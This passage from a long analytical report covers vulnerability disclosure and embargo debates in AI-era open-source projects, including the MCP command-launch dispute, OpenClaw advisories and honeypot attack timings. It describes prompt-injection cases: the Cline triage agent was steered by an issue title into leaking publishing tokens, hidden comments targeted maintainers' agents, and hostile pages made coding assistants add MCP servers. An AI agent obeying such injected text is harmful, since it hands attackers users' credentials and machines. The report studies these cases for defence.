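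Duplicate reports are an imperfect measure. They miss everyone who finds a bug and says nothing, including attackers. But some of the kernel's duplicates concern bugs someone had already fixed, and a report that arrives a month after the fix doesn't show that an embargo would have failed. To settle this, a project would have to count how many bugs drew a second, independent report before the fix came out, and compare AI-assisted finds with the rest.

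Some participants doubted that duplicates were so common. ROI AI (2026), writing from a company's sales address, had reported about a dozen issues to OpenStack, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. Bachmeyer answered that many maintainers now discard AI-generated reports without replying, so the lack of a reply is weak evidence that a report is new. ROI AI's other complaint, that OpenStack had made one of its serious reports public, deserves more weight. ROI AI said it would not have reported the bug if it had known this would happen. If enough researchers feel the same way, a rule meant to speed up fixes will reduce the number of bugs reported to maintainers.

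Some of Stanley's colleagues had other doubts. They said that new data takes around six months to reach a public model, which is longer than OpenStack's longest embargo, and that some business contracts forbid the provider to learn from prompts at all. This is a good answer to the worry about training data, but it doesn't address the simpler explanation for the duplicates, that many people are pointing the same model at the same code. The colleagues also said that AI searches are slow and expensive, so claiming that anyone can repeat one amounts to claiming that anyone can find anything with enough time and money.

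That last objection has weakened as more people have started looking for bugs. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 distinct finders credited in CVE records in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to people who had not been credited before. Few records name the tool used to find the bug, so AI's share of the increase is uncertain. But collisions should become more frequent as more people search the same popular code.

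### What a public description gives away

The kernel's compromise works only if an attacker can't easily rebuild the reproducer from the public part of the report. Peisach (2026), replying to Torvalds, objected that even if anyone could find a bug, few people have found it. AI makes bugs easier to spot, but someone still has to search for them, and a public report tells attackers where to look.

An experiment often cited against embargoes supports this objection. The security company Aisle took vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Mythos model had found, isolated the relevant code and showed it to eight small, cheap models. All of them detected the main FreeBSD vulnerability, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* presents this as a sign that anybody can now repeat such finds, but Aisle had already done the searching for the models. The kernel's developers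 ask reporters to name the suspected file and function, so a public report gives an attacker much the same advantage.

Models can also use a fix to develop an exploit. Lbath and colleagues describe how Mythos Preview wrote browser exploits within hours of seeing public patches, and how GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, developed attacks on six Firefox releases from information that was public on release day. Recorded attacks have not sped up correspondingly, but the demonstrations suggest that withholding the reproducer only modestly hinders a capable attacker, though it may stop a careless one.

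Both sides of the debate cite Dirty Frag, a kernel vulnerability that Hyunwoo Kim reported privately in spring 2026. The fix appeared in the kernel's public code during the embargo. Brad Spengler, a security researcher, posted a link to it without comment, which is how he usually points out a vulnerability fix. Another researcher, known as _SiCk, followed the link, worked out what the fix was for and published a working exploit on 7 May, five days before the embargo was due to end. To opponents of embargoes, this shows that an open-source project can't keep a vulnerability secret once it has written the fix. Peisach drew the opposite lesson, because the publicity brought the bug to a wide audience when users had no patch or CVE to act on.

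### Copy Fail and the distributors

Most people get the kernel from a distributor such as Ubuntu or Red Hat, which adapts the developers' code, tests it and ships its own updates. A fix can therefore be public for weeks before it reaches users.

The Copy Fail bug lets any user of a Linux machine become its administrator. *Severe Linux Copy Fail security flaw uncovered using AI scanning help* (Bonifield, 2026) reports that researchers found it with help from AI scanning and that it affected nearly every distribution released since 2017. The kernel's developers fixed it on 1 April. About four weeks later, a 732-byte exploit script became public that worked nearly 100% of the time on current versions of Ubuntu, Red Hat, SUSE and Amazon Linux. Techzine reports that nobody had told linux-distros, the private mailing list through which distributors prepare for such announcements. Arch Linux and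 Fedora had patches or mitigations when the news broke, but many other users had nothing to install.

This argument for secrecy is weaker than it first appears, because the fix had been public all along. An embargo after 1 April could have hidden only its significance. Skilled readers can often recognise a security fix in public code, as Spengler did with Dirty Frag a few weeks later, but busy distributors with thousands of changes to look through may miss it. Tarreau's habit of leaving details out of the accompanying notes makes this worse, since it keeps the warning from the people who need it and only slows down the experts.

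The kernel's rule might have helped here if it had existed in time. A public report would have made it clear to distributors that the change mattered, and the reporter would have withheld the script. But the rule doesn't specify when a reporter may publish a reproducer. A reporter could follow it, release the script the day after the kernel's own fix, and leave distributors no better off than they were with Copy Fail.

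A short private warning to distributors would have addressed the problem more directly. Alexander (2026), writing on oss-security, thought a carefully timed notice to linux-distros could still work well in some cases, but he couldn't blame researchers for avoiding the list. The security company Qualys had just announced that it would coordinate kernel vulnerabilities with the kernel's security team alone, because the two groups' policies were so different. The kernel's team starts an embargo when a fix is available, while linux-distros starts it at the first message, even if there is no fix. A reporter who writes to both on the same day therefore sets a deadline that the kernel's developers never agreed to.

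Some kernel developers have little sympathy for slow distributors. When a critic called the Copy Fail disclosure disastrous and said the kernel's process seemed hostile, Greg KH asked whether it was hostile to distributors that don't follow the kernel's stable releases. Bagnall was more accommodating and doubted that every project should have the same process, because some organisations employ engineers full-time to plan their OpenStack upgrades, while those engineers' workstations update curl without anyone noticing. He also thought AI had made simultaneous patching more important, because it helps unskilled attackers turn an announcement into an exploit.

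### When the bug is too dangerous to publish

PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the PHP programming language, is a harder case for both sides. PHP runs perhaps 70% of all websites, and the flaws could let a stranger take over a server. Researchers at the security company Calif found them in August 2026 with OpenAI's models, according to *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026). Lbath and colleagues note that three parties reported the same flaw within six weeks, although Krazit describes OpenAI and the security company Wiz as verifying Calif's discovery.

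The companies kept the flaws secret for about two months. The Hacker News reports that details leaked on 20 October, two days before the planned disclosure, and that PHP released its fixes the next day. Attackers had tried to exploit the flaws before the embargo ended. It isn't clear whether they found the flaws independently or learned of them from the leak.

The collision and the early attacks are what opponents of embargoes would have predicted. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small group of PHP's maintainers had known of the bug for two years, so secrecy had hardly made the fix urgent. Still, for a bug this severe, even a leaky embargo was probably better than having Calif describe the flaws on a public tracker in August. That would have exposed much of the web until they were fixed, in order to deny attackers an advantage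 they may not yet have had.

curl's maintainers have drawn their line by severity. Since 26 October 2026 they have asked people to report vulnerabilities of low or medium severity as public issues, and they keep only high and critical ones private. Daniel Stenberg explains in posts alongside *Scrutinize our assessments* that over 90% of recent submissions were quickly judged to be less than high. Reporters in doubt can still write privately.

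Stenberg's argument is that his maintainers are overwhelmed and need the help, not that these bugs are already public. He admits that this is worse for users because attackers will have a slightly longer window. His rule seems better than the kernel's for most projects because it exposes users only to bugs that can do limited harm and doesn't depend on reporters being honest about how they found them. It does depend on someone judging severity correctly before publication, but Stenberg says that researchers almost never understate their own findings.

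### What AI projects do with such reports

Agent platforms have so far responded to the flood of reports in other ways. OpenClaw asks for stronger evidence, gives weak reports lower priority, and keeps a private route for exploits. Apache Magpie, the framework of agent skills, keeps its embargoes but tries to make them short. Researchers who test agent software still use conventional embargoes. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of internet-facing servers that connect AI agents to tools, gave maintainers 90 days. Of its 68 advisories, 19 were public at the time of writing and 49 still under embargo.

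OpenAI's bug-finding programme handles some bugs in public and others through private coordinated disclosure. According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), the programme produced 64 proposed code changes and 51 issues across 19 open-source projects in its first week, and many more findings were still in coordinated disclosure. All of these came from people working with frontier models, so the organisers evidently don't think that AI assistance alone is reason enough to treat a bug as public.

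The kernel's rule would suit some agent vulnerabilities better than others. If a platform doesn't check a user's permissions on one command, maintainers can describe the mistake publicly and withhold the script that exploits it. With a prompt injection, there may be nothing left to withhold, because the attack is ordinary text. A clear account of what the hostile page asks the agent to do already gives readers most of the exploit, and they can use a model to write the rest.

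The kernel's developers also hold that a bug nobody can reproduce isn't a security bug. That standard is sensible for an operating system but poor for prompt injections, which may work only some of the time.

OpenClaw's maintainers could provide some of the missing evidence by counting the duplicates among the project's 1,309 private advisories. If most valid reports arrived two or three times before a fix, they would have good reason to handle at least the less severe ones in public. If few did, private handling would still be giving users some time before others found the bugs.

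## Who decides that a weakness is "by design"?

The four positions first differ on who judges a report. Under position one, the maintainers do. Under position two, they write a document against which reports are judged, and under position three, an independent panel makes part of the judgement. The judgement matters less under position four, because a report that is already public can't be denied a private channel it no longer needs.

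If a maintainer decides that a dangerous behaviour is "by design", the reporter usually loses the private conversation, the CVE and any prospect of a fix. A 2026 dispute over the Model Context Protocol (MCP) shows how far the effects can spread when many products depend on the software.

### The command in the configuration

MCP is an open standard that lets AI models use outside tools and data. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic created it in late 2024 and donated it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. An AI application connects to programs called MCP servers, which provide tools such as a database search. If a server is on the same machine, the application can start it and communicate with it through standard input and output (STDIO).

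The application's configuration names a command and its arguments. Anthropic's software development kit (SDK), the library that developers use to add MCP to their products, runs that command as a new process and exchanges messages with it. The application gets a connection if the command starts an MCP server and an error if it does something else, but by the time the error appears, the command has already run.

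This is harmless in the setting Anthropic designed MCP for, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as one application communicating with a local process. The person who writes the configuration owns the machine and could have run the command anyway. It becomes a problem when a product with a web interface lets visitors fill in the configuration, because their commands then run on the product's server.

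Researchers at the security company OX Security noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that let users supply the command for their own MCP server. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that the researchers first blamed a component by the software company LangChain, then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's SDK. They contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, Anthropic replied that this was "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and that the design was "a secure default". The blog's author develops a rival product and openly sides with OX, but ITPro also reports that Anthropic called the behaviour expected.

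Anthropic later revised its security policy to advise caution with MCP adapters, especially STDIO ones, but did not change the code. According to OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, Anthropic raised no objection when OX said it intended to publish. That response was consistent, since a vendor has no reason to request an embargo on behaviour it considers normal. OX published in April, after more than 30 private disclosures to individual projects.

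### One launcher, different verdicts

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists 17 affected products, three of them unnamed. Twelve have CVEs. The MCP SDK has none and appears in a separate list of rejected reports. All these products could start a command in much the same way, so the outcome of each report depended largely on who could supply the command and how much the vendor trusted that person.

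| Product | Who could supply the command | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MCP SDK | Whoever the developer allows | Rejected as expected behaviour |
| LiteLLM | A logged-in user | CVE and a fix |
| Bisheng | Anyone who registered an account | CVE and a fix |
| Upsonic | Someone who could define a task | CVE and a warning to users |
| Windsurf | A hostile web page, with no approval from the user | CVE |
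| Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot | The assistant, once the user approves an edit | Rejected |
| Letta | A logged-in user | Fix on the hosted service, no CVE listed |
| LangFlow | Anyone who could reach the server | No CVE listed |

Windsurf and the four products below it are coding assistants. Hostile text can cause such an assistant to add an MCP server to its own configuration file, and the server's command then runs on the user's machine. Windsurf made the change without asking the user, and the flaw received a critical CVE. The other four asked for at least one approval. Their makers consider that consent, so they rejected the reports, although OX says that users may approve the edit without knowing what is in it.

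ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that the problem isn't a valid vulnerability because the file change needs "explicit user permission". That reasoning applies to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, but not to a web product where a stranger supplies the command without the server owner's approval.

The Model Context Protocol's security guidance now requires applications with one-click server installation to show the user the exact command in full, warn that it is dangerous, and get explicit approval. The requirement doesn't mention an assistant that edits its own configuration, but the risk is the same. By that standard, a user who approves a command without being shown it in full hasn't consented to it.

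CVEs also covered the flaws unevenly. The DocsGPT and Letta web pages offered only remote connections, but both servers still accepted a hand-made request to start a local command. Both companies fixed their hosted services, yet OX lists a CVE for DocsGPT and none for Letta. It also lists none for LangFlow, despite rating that flaw critical. A security team that relied on CVE alerts could miss the serious flaws in Letta and LangFlow, and would find no entry for the SDK that connects them.

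### Is the SDK at fault?

Anthropic's strongest argument is that STDIO exists to run a command. MCP Playground Online points out that the SDK can't determine which commands a developer considers safe. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* reports that the security company ARMO compares STDIO to *git clone* and *npm install*, everyday developer commands that also bring in other people's code.

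The technical account in OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* gives Anthropic some support. It presents a fixed command, written by the developer, as the intended use of the SDK, and calls passing users' input to the SDK "bad practice". A developer who follows the intended use isn't exposed to this attack, contrary to OX's claim that everyone who builds on MCP inherits it.

The headline numbers are also less alarming than they look. The 150 million downloads figure appears to combine about 73 million for Anthropic's Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for the FastMCP library. Many of those downloads must come from people who only start fixed programs on their own computers. According to flyingpenguin, OX found 7,374 vulnerable servers on the public internet; the 200,000 figure is an estimate. Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, also considers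 the technical finding narrower than the headline suggests.

But so many teams made the same mistake that it is hard to blame individual carelessness. Besides its own cases, OX lists five CVEs from 2025 and 2026 with the same cause, which other researchers had reported as separate bugs. The OX researchers told ITPro that "developers are not security engineers." Libraries such as FastMCP and LangChain's adapter pass the configuration to Anthropic's code unchanged, and the SDK gives no warning, so a developer may not realise that text entered on a settings page is passed to a command launcher.

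Some developers saw the danger but failed to prevent it. Flowise and Upsonic let users run only certain commands, and OX got around both restrictions by hiding its own command in the arguments of a permitted one. OX takes this as proof that product makers can't solve the problem with filters. The bypasses also count against one of OX's own proposals, a list of permitted commands in the SDK, which might have failed the same way.

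The safest of OX's three other proposals would let users choose only from complete commands, arguments included, that the developer had prepared. Strangers couldn't run anything else, but users would lose the freedom to add any server, which some products offer as a feature. Another proposal would have marketplaces require signed security information from the makers of MCP servers. This matters because nine of the 11 marketplaces OX tried accepted a malicious test server, but it wouldn't help with a command that a visitor types into a web page.

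The remaining proposal would require developers to switch on a setting before the SDK runs a command that can vary. It seems the best trade-off of the four because it would block no legitimate use and developers would see the warning while writing the risky line. But maintainers could then cite the setting when closing reports, as OpenClaw does with options that have "dangerous" in their names.

*200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* describes both sides as technically coherent. They disagreed partly because Anthropic was asking whether the SDK had violated a security guarantee, while OX was asking whether its design would keep leading other people to introduce vulnerabilities. OX's report on the SDK was therefore closer to a threat submission, while its reports on LiteLLM and the rest were live exploit reports. Anthropic could have accepted the design problem as a threat without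 agreeing that the SDK had a vulnerability. Apache Magpie's VALID-HARDENING category would suit such a case.

### What changed after April

MCP's largest revision since its launch came out on 28 July 2026. The main changes announced in Model Context Protocol (2026) affect how servers keep track of requests, how users authorise access and how the project retires old features. None restricts the commands that STDIO can start. In its guidance after the revision, the project states that STDIO "itself is not inherently vulnerable" and still recommends it for local servers, because it allows only the application that started a server to access it.

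The revision may even have increased developers' responsibilities. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the revision moves enforcement from the protocol to developers and the systems they run. The network company Akamai reached a similar view but credited the revision with removing some older risks, according to SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026).

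The MCP project's *Security Policy* now limits which STDIO reports are in scope. A copy from July explains that the SDK doesn't protect an application and its local server from each other, because each already has enough power to harm the other. If a report shows only that one can crash or stall the other, the reporter should file it as an ordinary bug. The report stays in scope if an attacker can reach the faulty code over one of MCP's remote connections or can escape a sandbox. OX's cases fit neither exception neatly, because the attacker reaches the launcher through another company's web page.

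The subject isn't fully settled. According to Model Context Protocol, the project's security interest group lists STDIO process isolation among the topics it shares with the working group on connections.

### Shared causes behind OpenClaw's patches

With MCP, the maintainers of the shared code rejected the general problem, while product makers accepted specific cases of it. Something similar can happen inside one project. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* looks for common causes behind 470 advisories, which arrived in three waves. A coordinated audit produced 73 by 16 February 2026, another 150 came in the last 12 days of February, and 247 more followed by 15 April.

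The clearest common cause was the way OpenClaw checked identity. An OpenClaw owner can list the people whose messages the agent will obey. On several chat services, OpenClaw matched senders to this list by permanent account number, but also by display name or username, which people can change. On Nextcloud Talk, anyone could pass the check by taking an approved person's name. Of the 35 advisories about chat services in February, the researchers found 13 of this kind. Developers had written the code for each service separately, so they had to repair each one. The researchers argue that one shared identity check would have prevented all 13.

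OpenClaw's weakness on Telegram was deliberate. The software had an automated test to confirm that the agent obeyed people whom the owner had listed by username. When the maintainers fixed the problem, they reversed the test, which now confirms that OpenClaw blocks messages from people listed that way. The original behaviour was a vulnerability even though it was intended, so a developer's intention is poor evidence that a behaviour is safe.

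The maintainers also treated three ways around OpenClaw's text-based command check as separate bugs, and patched them between 22 and 24 February. In one, a user who approved BusyBox, a program that contains many smaller tools, could unknowingly approve every later command run through it. OpenClaw's developers had to write a new module for such programs because the original check could not recognise them.

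Suppose someone had warned OpenClaw in January that the text of a command can't reveal everything it will do. The warning would have covered all three bugs, but the sender would have had no faulty line to cite and no proof of concept. Under the acceptance rules OpenClaw later published, three narrow reports with working attacks would each have earned an advisory, while the general warning would have been a weak report and would have had to go through OpenClaw's public threat process instead. Requiring a demonstrated breach filters out many unfounded reports, but it also favours reports of individual bugs over reports of their underlying cause.

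Judging reports separately can also understate their severity. The researchers describe three flaws, each rated moderate or high. A maintainer might reasonably have postponed fixing any one of them, but an attacker could combine all three. The first two let a manipulated agent send the gateway's access token to an outside server. With the token, the attacker could use the third to rewrite the list of approved commands and then run anything on the owner's computer.

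The researchers grouped the flaws in hindsight, after seeing the fixes. They don't show that a redesign would have been quicker than patching, and users needed the patches in the meantime. Still, 13 versions of one mistake are good evidence that the design was at fault.

### Whose configuration is a fair test?

Researchers and maintainers can also disagree about which configuration of a product should be tested. *Agents of Chaos*, a paper that circulated in February 2026, describes how 20 researchers spent two weeks attacking six OpenClaw agents. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, concedes that they found "ugly failures" but objects to the test conditions. In a post on OpenClaw's blog, he says that the researchers gave the agents administrator rights and broad access to the command line, turned off the guardrails and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what an ordinary user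 would get. He adds that the paper now includes a brief acknowledgement that the guardrails were off, but that the headlines about it haven't changed.

If that account is right, the study can show what happens when an owner removes the protections and lets other people talk to the agent, but not how often a default installation fails. Some owners do run OpenClaw without its protections, as one of the Reddit posts in Akhond and colleagues' study showed.

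Part of the tested setup has also become more common, since a single operator's agent now runs commands without asking by default. The bigger difference is that the researchers shared their agents with attackers. Steinberger responds by pointing to OpenClaw's rule of one trusted operator. But people can easily share an agent in Discord and other group chats, and even a sole owner's agent reads emails and web pages written by strangers.

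The two sides could settle much of this by testing the same attacks on both the default settings and the weaker ones. The maintainers couldn't blame the configuration for attacks that worked on both, and attacks that worked only on the weaker settings would show how much protection the guardrails provide. OpenClaw could help by publishing a recommended setup for groups that include untrusted people, so researchers could test something other than their own setup.

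### What "invalid" measures

OpenClaw closed 746 of its first 1,309 private reports as invalid under a standard it wrote itself, so the figure reflects that standard as much as it reflects the reporters. A project that promised no protections could reject every report it received. If OpenClaw promised to keep colleagues on a shared gateway from reading each other's chats, some of the rejected reports would become valid without any change in the software or the danger.

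Position two is circular. The threat model justifies the rejections, and the high rejection rate then makes the reporters look careless and the threat model look necessary. The rate measures the gap between what reporters expect of a product and what its makers promise. A wide gap suggests that users may have the wrong expectations too, but the rate can't show that a product is safe. The rates of two projects are comparable only if their promises are similar.

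Researchers also set their own standards. OX rated most of its cases critical, including some that required the attacker to log in first, and counted every download in its headline.

An outsider can avoid this circular reasoning by judging the threat model itself. One way is to sample rejected reports and ask what a reasonable user would have expected, in line with CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, which includes implicit policies. Another is to check whether the project published an exclusion before the report arrived, which gives fair notice, or wrote it afterwards, perhaps only as a defence. By this test, Anthropic's advice to be careful with STDIO should help later developers but can't count against OX's January report.

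### Who could overrule the maintainer?

The CVE Program lets a reporter appeal a refusal to a higher body, and a contested record can stay public with a "disputed" label. For MCP, the first obstacle would have been getting a record at all, because the project obtains its CVEs from GitHub while handling a private advisory, and a report that the maintainers have closed doesn't reach that step. A disputed CVE for the SDK would have given security teams something to search for, but it would also have triggered alerts for every product that contains the SDK, including those that only ever start one fixed program. Separate CVEs for the exposed products are more precise.

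An outside coordinator seems better suited to handling a weakness in a shared design. CERT/CC would have been a good fit for the MCP case, which involved many vendors and a dispute over whether there was a problem. It could have described the risk in a public notice without waiting for Anthropic to call it a vulnerability, and contacted the product makers together, whereas OX had to run more than 30 disclosures itself. But neither CERT/CC nor FLARE-AI, which only passes reports on, could have made Anthropic change the SDK.

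An easier remedy is for maintainers to publish their reasons whenever they close a report as by design, so that outsiders can test them. OX published the reasons vendors gave for rejecting its reports. Three were common: the product is meant to let users run code, the developers who build on it are responsible for using it safely, or a sandbox contains the damage. OX accepts that a sandbox can protect other users' data, but notes that an attacker could still use the server to mine cryptocurrency or relay traffic. Maintainers who consider the behaviour normal can hardly object that publication would reveal a secret, but they should first give the makers of exposed products time to act.

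Even when maintainers are right that a weakness is by design, they may have a duty to products that depend on their software. Under MCP's policy, whoever receives a report about one official SDK should check whether the others share the fault and release the fixes together. The policy doesn't extend this to products that use the SDKs. Before closing a report as by design, maintainers could check whether the behaviour would be a vulnerability in well-known products that depend on their software and, if so, pass the report on privately.

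Product makers can act without waiting for a verdict on the protocol. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that five organisations repaired a different flaw in their own MCP servers, which let an attacker make the server send requests to addresses it shouldn't reach. They included Google, a French government agency and an Indonesian city, according to Syed Anas Mohiuddin, the researcher who found the flaw. These repairs protect only the users of those servers, and anyone else who made the same mistake still has to find out about it.

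## Does publishing an exploit get users attacked?

Position one assumes that attackers will read a public exploit and use it before users can protect themselves. An attack on Cline, an open-source AI coding tool with more than five million installs, began in January 2026, before a researcher published a way to take over the tool's release process on 9 February. The case still seems to confirm the assumption, because somebody released an unauthorised version of Cline's software eight days after publication. In *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), Snyk, a security company that works with Cline, wrote that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after the disclosure.

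### Cline, date by date

Cline's maintainers used an AI agent to sort new GitHub issues. Anyone could open an issue, and the agent read the title alongside its own instructions, so an attacker could use the title to give the agent orders. The agent could run commands but had little access to anything valuable. However, it shared a store of temporary files with Cline's nightly release process, which held the tokens for publishing the software. An attacker could use the agent to plant altered files in that store, wait for the nightly release to load them, and copy the tokens.

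Adnan Khan, who found the flaw, described it in *Clinejection* (2026) on the blog adnanthekhan. Cline gave its own account in its *Post-mortem* (2026). In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), Bargury used an archive of public GitHub activity to recover events missing from both accounts.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the triage agent | Khan, Cline |
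| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately | Khan, Cline |
| 2 January | Khan's test attacks are visible in a public copy of Cline's repository | Bargury |
| 8 and 18 January | Khan follows up and gets no reply | Khan |
| 28 January | An attacker opens a hostile issue on Cline's own tracker | Bargury |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly releases fail in a way that suggests tampering | Khan |
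| 7 February | Khan tries once more and gets only a ticket number | Khan |
| 9 February | Khan publishes, and Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes | Khan, Cline |
| 17 February | Someone publishes the unauthorised package | Khan, Cline |

Khan and Cline agree on every date they both give. Cline doesn't list the follow-ups, but admits that it left the report unaddressed until Khan went public. The evidence for the January issue comes from Bargury. The person who opened the issue closed it after about five minutes and retitled it "user error". The issue has since disappeared from GitHub, but the archive kept a copy.

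After removing the agent, Cline began replacing its publishing tokens. It deleted the wrong token for npm, the service that distributes its command-line tool, and left the exposed one working. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to hold valid Cline credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked all the old tokens. The exposed npm token still worked, and someone used it six days later.

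The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours and also installed the agent platform OpenClaw on users' computers. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads. That is about normal for eight hours, since AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* puts the package's usual traffic at around 90,000 downloads a week. Users came to little harm because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the attacker had changed nothing else of substance.

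### What the order of events supports

Khan's blog post can't have started the attack. The hostile issue appeared 12 days before the post, and the nightly releases started failing nine days before it. Anyone who learned of the flaw from the post had about half an hour to use the triage agent before Cline removed it. The attacker therefore probably had the token already, though the publicity may have influenced when they used it. Bargury thinks the same person opened the January issue and published the February package, but nobody has shown this.

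Khan's tests are more likely to have helped the attacker. Khan tried the attack on a public copy of Cline's repository. The attacker's issue closely resembled the test issues there and used the same invented name for a helper program. Bargury concludes that the attacker was probably watching Khan's public activity on GitHub.

It is reasonable to infer that Khan's tests helped the attacker, but the attacker may not have needed them to find the flaw. The same account had tried a different attack on a repository owned by the software company New Relic a day earlier, so its owner was already looking for weak automation. Cline's configuration was public, and the security company Aikido had already described the general mistake. The tests may have led the attacker to Cline, or they may only have saved the attacker from having to write the attack.

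Reporting an exploit privately protects users less if the reporter tests it in public. Khan could have tested the exploit just as well on a private copy of the repository. Projects' reporting instructions usually focus on where to send the report, but they could also ask reporters to test on a private copy.

The case also counts against waiting too long to publish. Cline did nothing for 39 days after receiving the private report, then acted within 30 minutes of publication. If Khan had published on 1 January and Cline had reacted as quickly, it would have removed the agent almost four weeks before the attack. But Khan couldn't have known that. If the maintainers had been away for New Year, anyone with a GitHub account could have used the published instructions until they returned.

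### When an AI agent reads the issue

A public exploit is usually dangerous because a person can read it and use it on someone else. On an issue tracker with a triage agent, an exploit may do damage as soon as it is posted, because the agent reads each new issue automatically and may have access to the project's credentials. This can happen even if the person who posted the exploit meant no harm.

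Submission B, the web page that extracted a stored key, would carry this risk. If its sender pasted the page into a public issue, the project's triage agent would receive the same instructions that had worked on the agent platform. The agent might ignore them, but if it followed them, the damage would depend on the permissions the maintainers had given it.

People often quote attacks for honest reasons. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched a month of GitHub posts for phrases typical of prompt injection. Excluding posts by repository owners and AI review tools left 123 candidates. Of these, 29 were vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted an attack, and a triage agent might have to read all 29.

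Deliberate attacks are much rarer, at least in hidden text. Nakibly and Babo also searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub doesn't display but that an agent receives in full. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents, or about one in 3.3 million. More than half were aimed at a maintainer's own triage, review or testing agent. About one in five named that agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently studied the project first. The count leaves out attacks in visible text, such as the issue title used against Cline.

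The researchers then replayed the 43 attacks against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, but none worked once the researchers removed the hidden comments. Removing comments is an easy and sensible defence against hidden text, but it doesn't help with an exploit quoted openly in a report, because the agent has to read that text to triage the issue.

Many projects also give their agents too much power. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), Wang, Hou and colleagues analysed 13,392 automated workflows that used AI, from 10,792 repositories, and confirmed 496 vulnerabilities that an outsider could exploit by posting text such as an issue or comment. In some, the text could steer the agent's use of its tools. In others, a later script used the agent's answer without checking it, so an attacker could do harm by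 influencing that answer.

Of the 1,033 add-ons for these workflows that Wang and colleagues examined, only 21 offered explicit control over who could start the AI. Cline's add-on could restrict access, but the maintainers had set it to accept everyone, since a triage agent is of little use if it doesn't run on issues from strangers.

A private form keeps a pasted exploit away from the public triage agent, but not from any agent the maintainers use to sort private reports. Limiting the agent's permissions is a better safeguard because it works in both places. Cline says any future triage agent will have read-only access and no command line. Khan also recommends that release processes stop loading shared temporary files and that nightly releases use separate credentials. With these limits, a hostile issue might still mislead the agent, but an attacker could not easily reach the publishing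 tokens.

### From advisory to first attack

Security companies measure how quickly attackers respond to publication by running honeypots, decoy systems that record attempts to break in. In spring 2026, Sysdig, which sells security monitoring, timed the first attempts on four AI products. *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) covers the workflow builder Langflow, *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) covers the programming notebook Marimo, *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) covers LMDeploy, which runs AI models on a server, and *CVE-2026-44338* (Clark, 2026) covers the agent framework PraisonAI.

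| Product | Advisory | Delay | First activity aimed at the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 17 March | About 20 hours | A scanner running a working exploit |
| Marimo | 8 April | 9 hours 41 minutes | An attacker who went on to steal decoy credentials |
| LMDeploy | 21 April | 12 hours 31 minutes | An attacker probing the server's internal network |
| PraisonAI | 11 May | 3 hours 44 minutes | A scanner checking whether the flaw was present |

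Sysdig knew of no public reproducer for Langflow, Marimo or LMDeploy when these attempts began. The attackers apparently worked from the advisories, which named the faulty part and explained what was wrong with it. Marimo, for instance, had left a command terminal open to anyone who connected, so an attacker needed little more than the terminal's address. Withholding the reproducer gains users very little time when a flaw is this simple, but it should help more when an attack has several difficult steps.

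The delays were short, but few attackers were involved at first. Sysdig saw six IP addresses attack its Langflow decoys in the first 48 hours. Four sent the same code and probably belonged to one operator, and the other two sent stolen data to the same server. In Marimo's first 12 hours, one address exploited the flaw while 125 others probed without exploiting it. The attacks continued, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that Sysdig counted 662 exploit events from 11 addresses between 11 and 14 April.

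The PraisonAI figure measures a less serious event than the other three. The scanner confirmed that it could list the product's agents without logging in, but didn't try to run them. An attacker might have returned later with that information, but Sysdig didn't observe a completed attack.

The LMDeploy figure depends on which publication date is used. The project published its own advisory on 18 April, three and a half days before the first recorded attempt. Sysdig counts from 21 April, when the advisory reached GitHub's main list, because project-level advisories are hard to find unless someone is watching the project. Sysdig set up its decoy only after the advisory reached that list, so it would have missed any earlier attack. The timing therefore doesn't show that attackers follow the main list and overlook individual projects.

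Other companies have also seen attackers target AI software. Expert Insights' *Attackers Exploit Enterprise AI Infrastructure To Launch Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that decoys run by Zenity Labs recorded hundreds of attempts to exploit LiteLLM, a gateway to AI models, on the day its developers patched a critical flaw. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes sustained attacks on decoys that included Flowise and Langflow, in which attackers adapted their tools to each product.

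Attackers don't always exploit a flaw quickly. The developers of Flowise, another tool for building AI workflows, released a fix for a critical flaw in September 2025. According to SecurityWeek, the security company VulnCheck saw the first attempts to exploit the flaw more than six months later. Earlier attacks may have escaped notice, but the case helps balance Sysdig's reports, which concentrate on flaws that attackers exploited within a day.

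### Hours or months?

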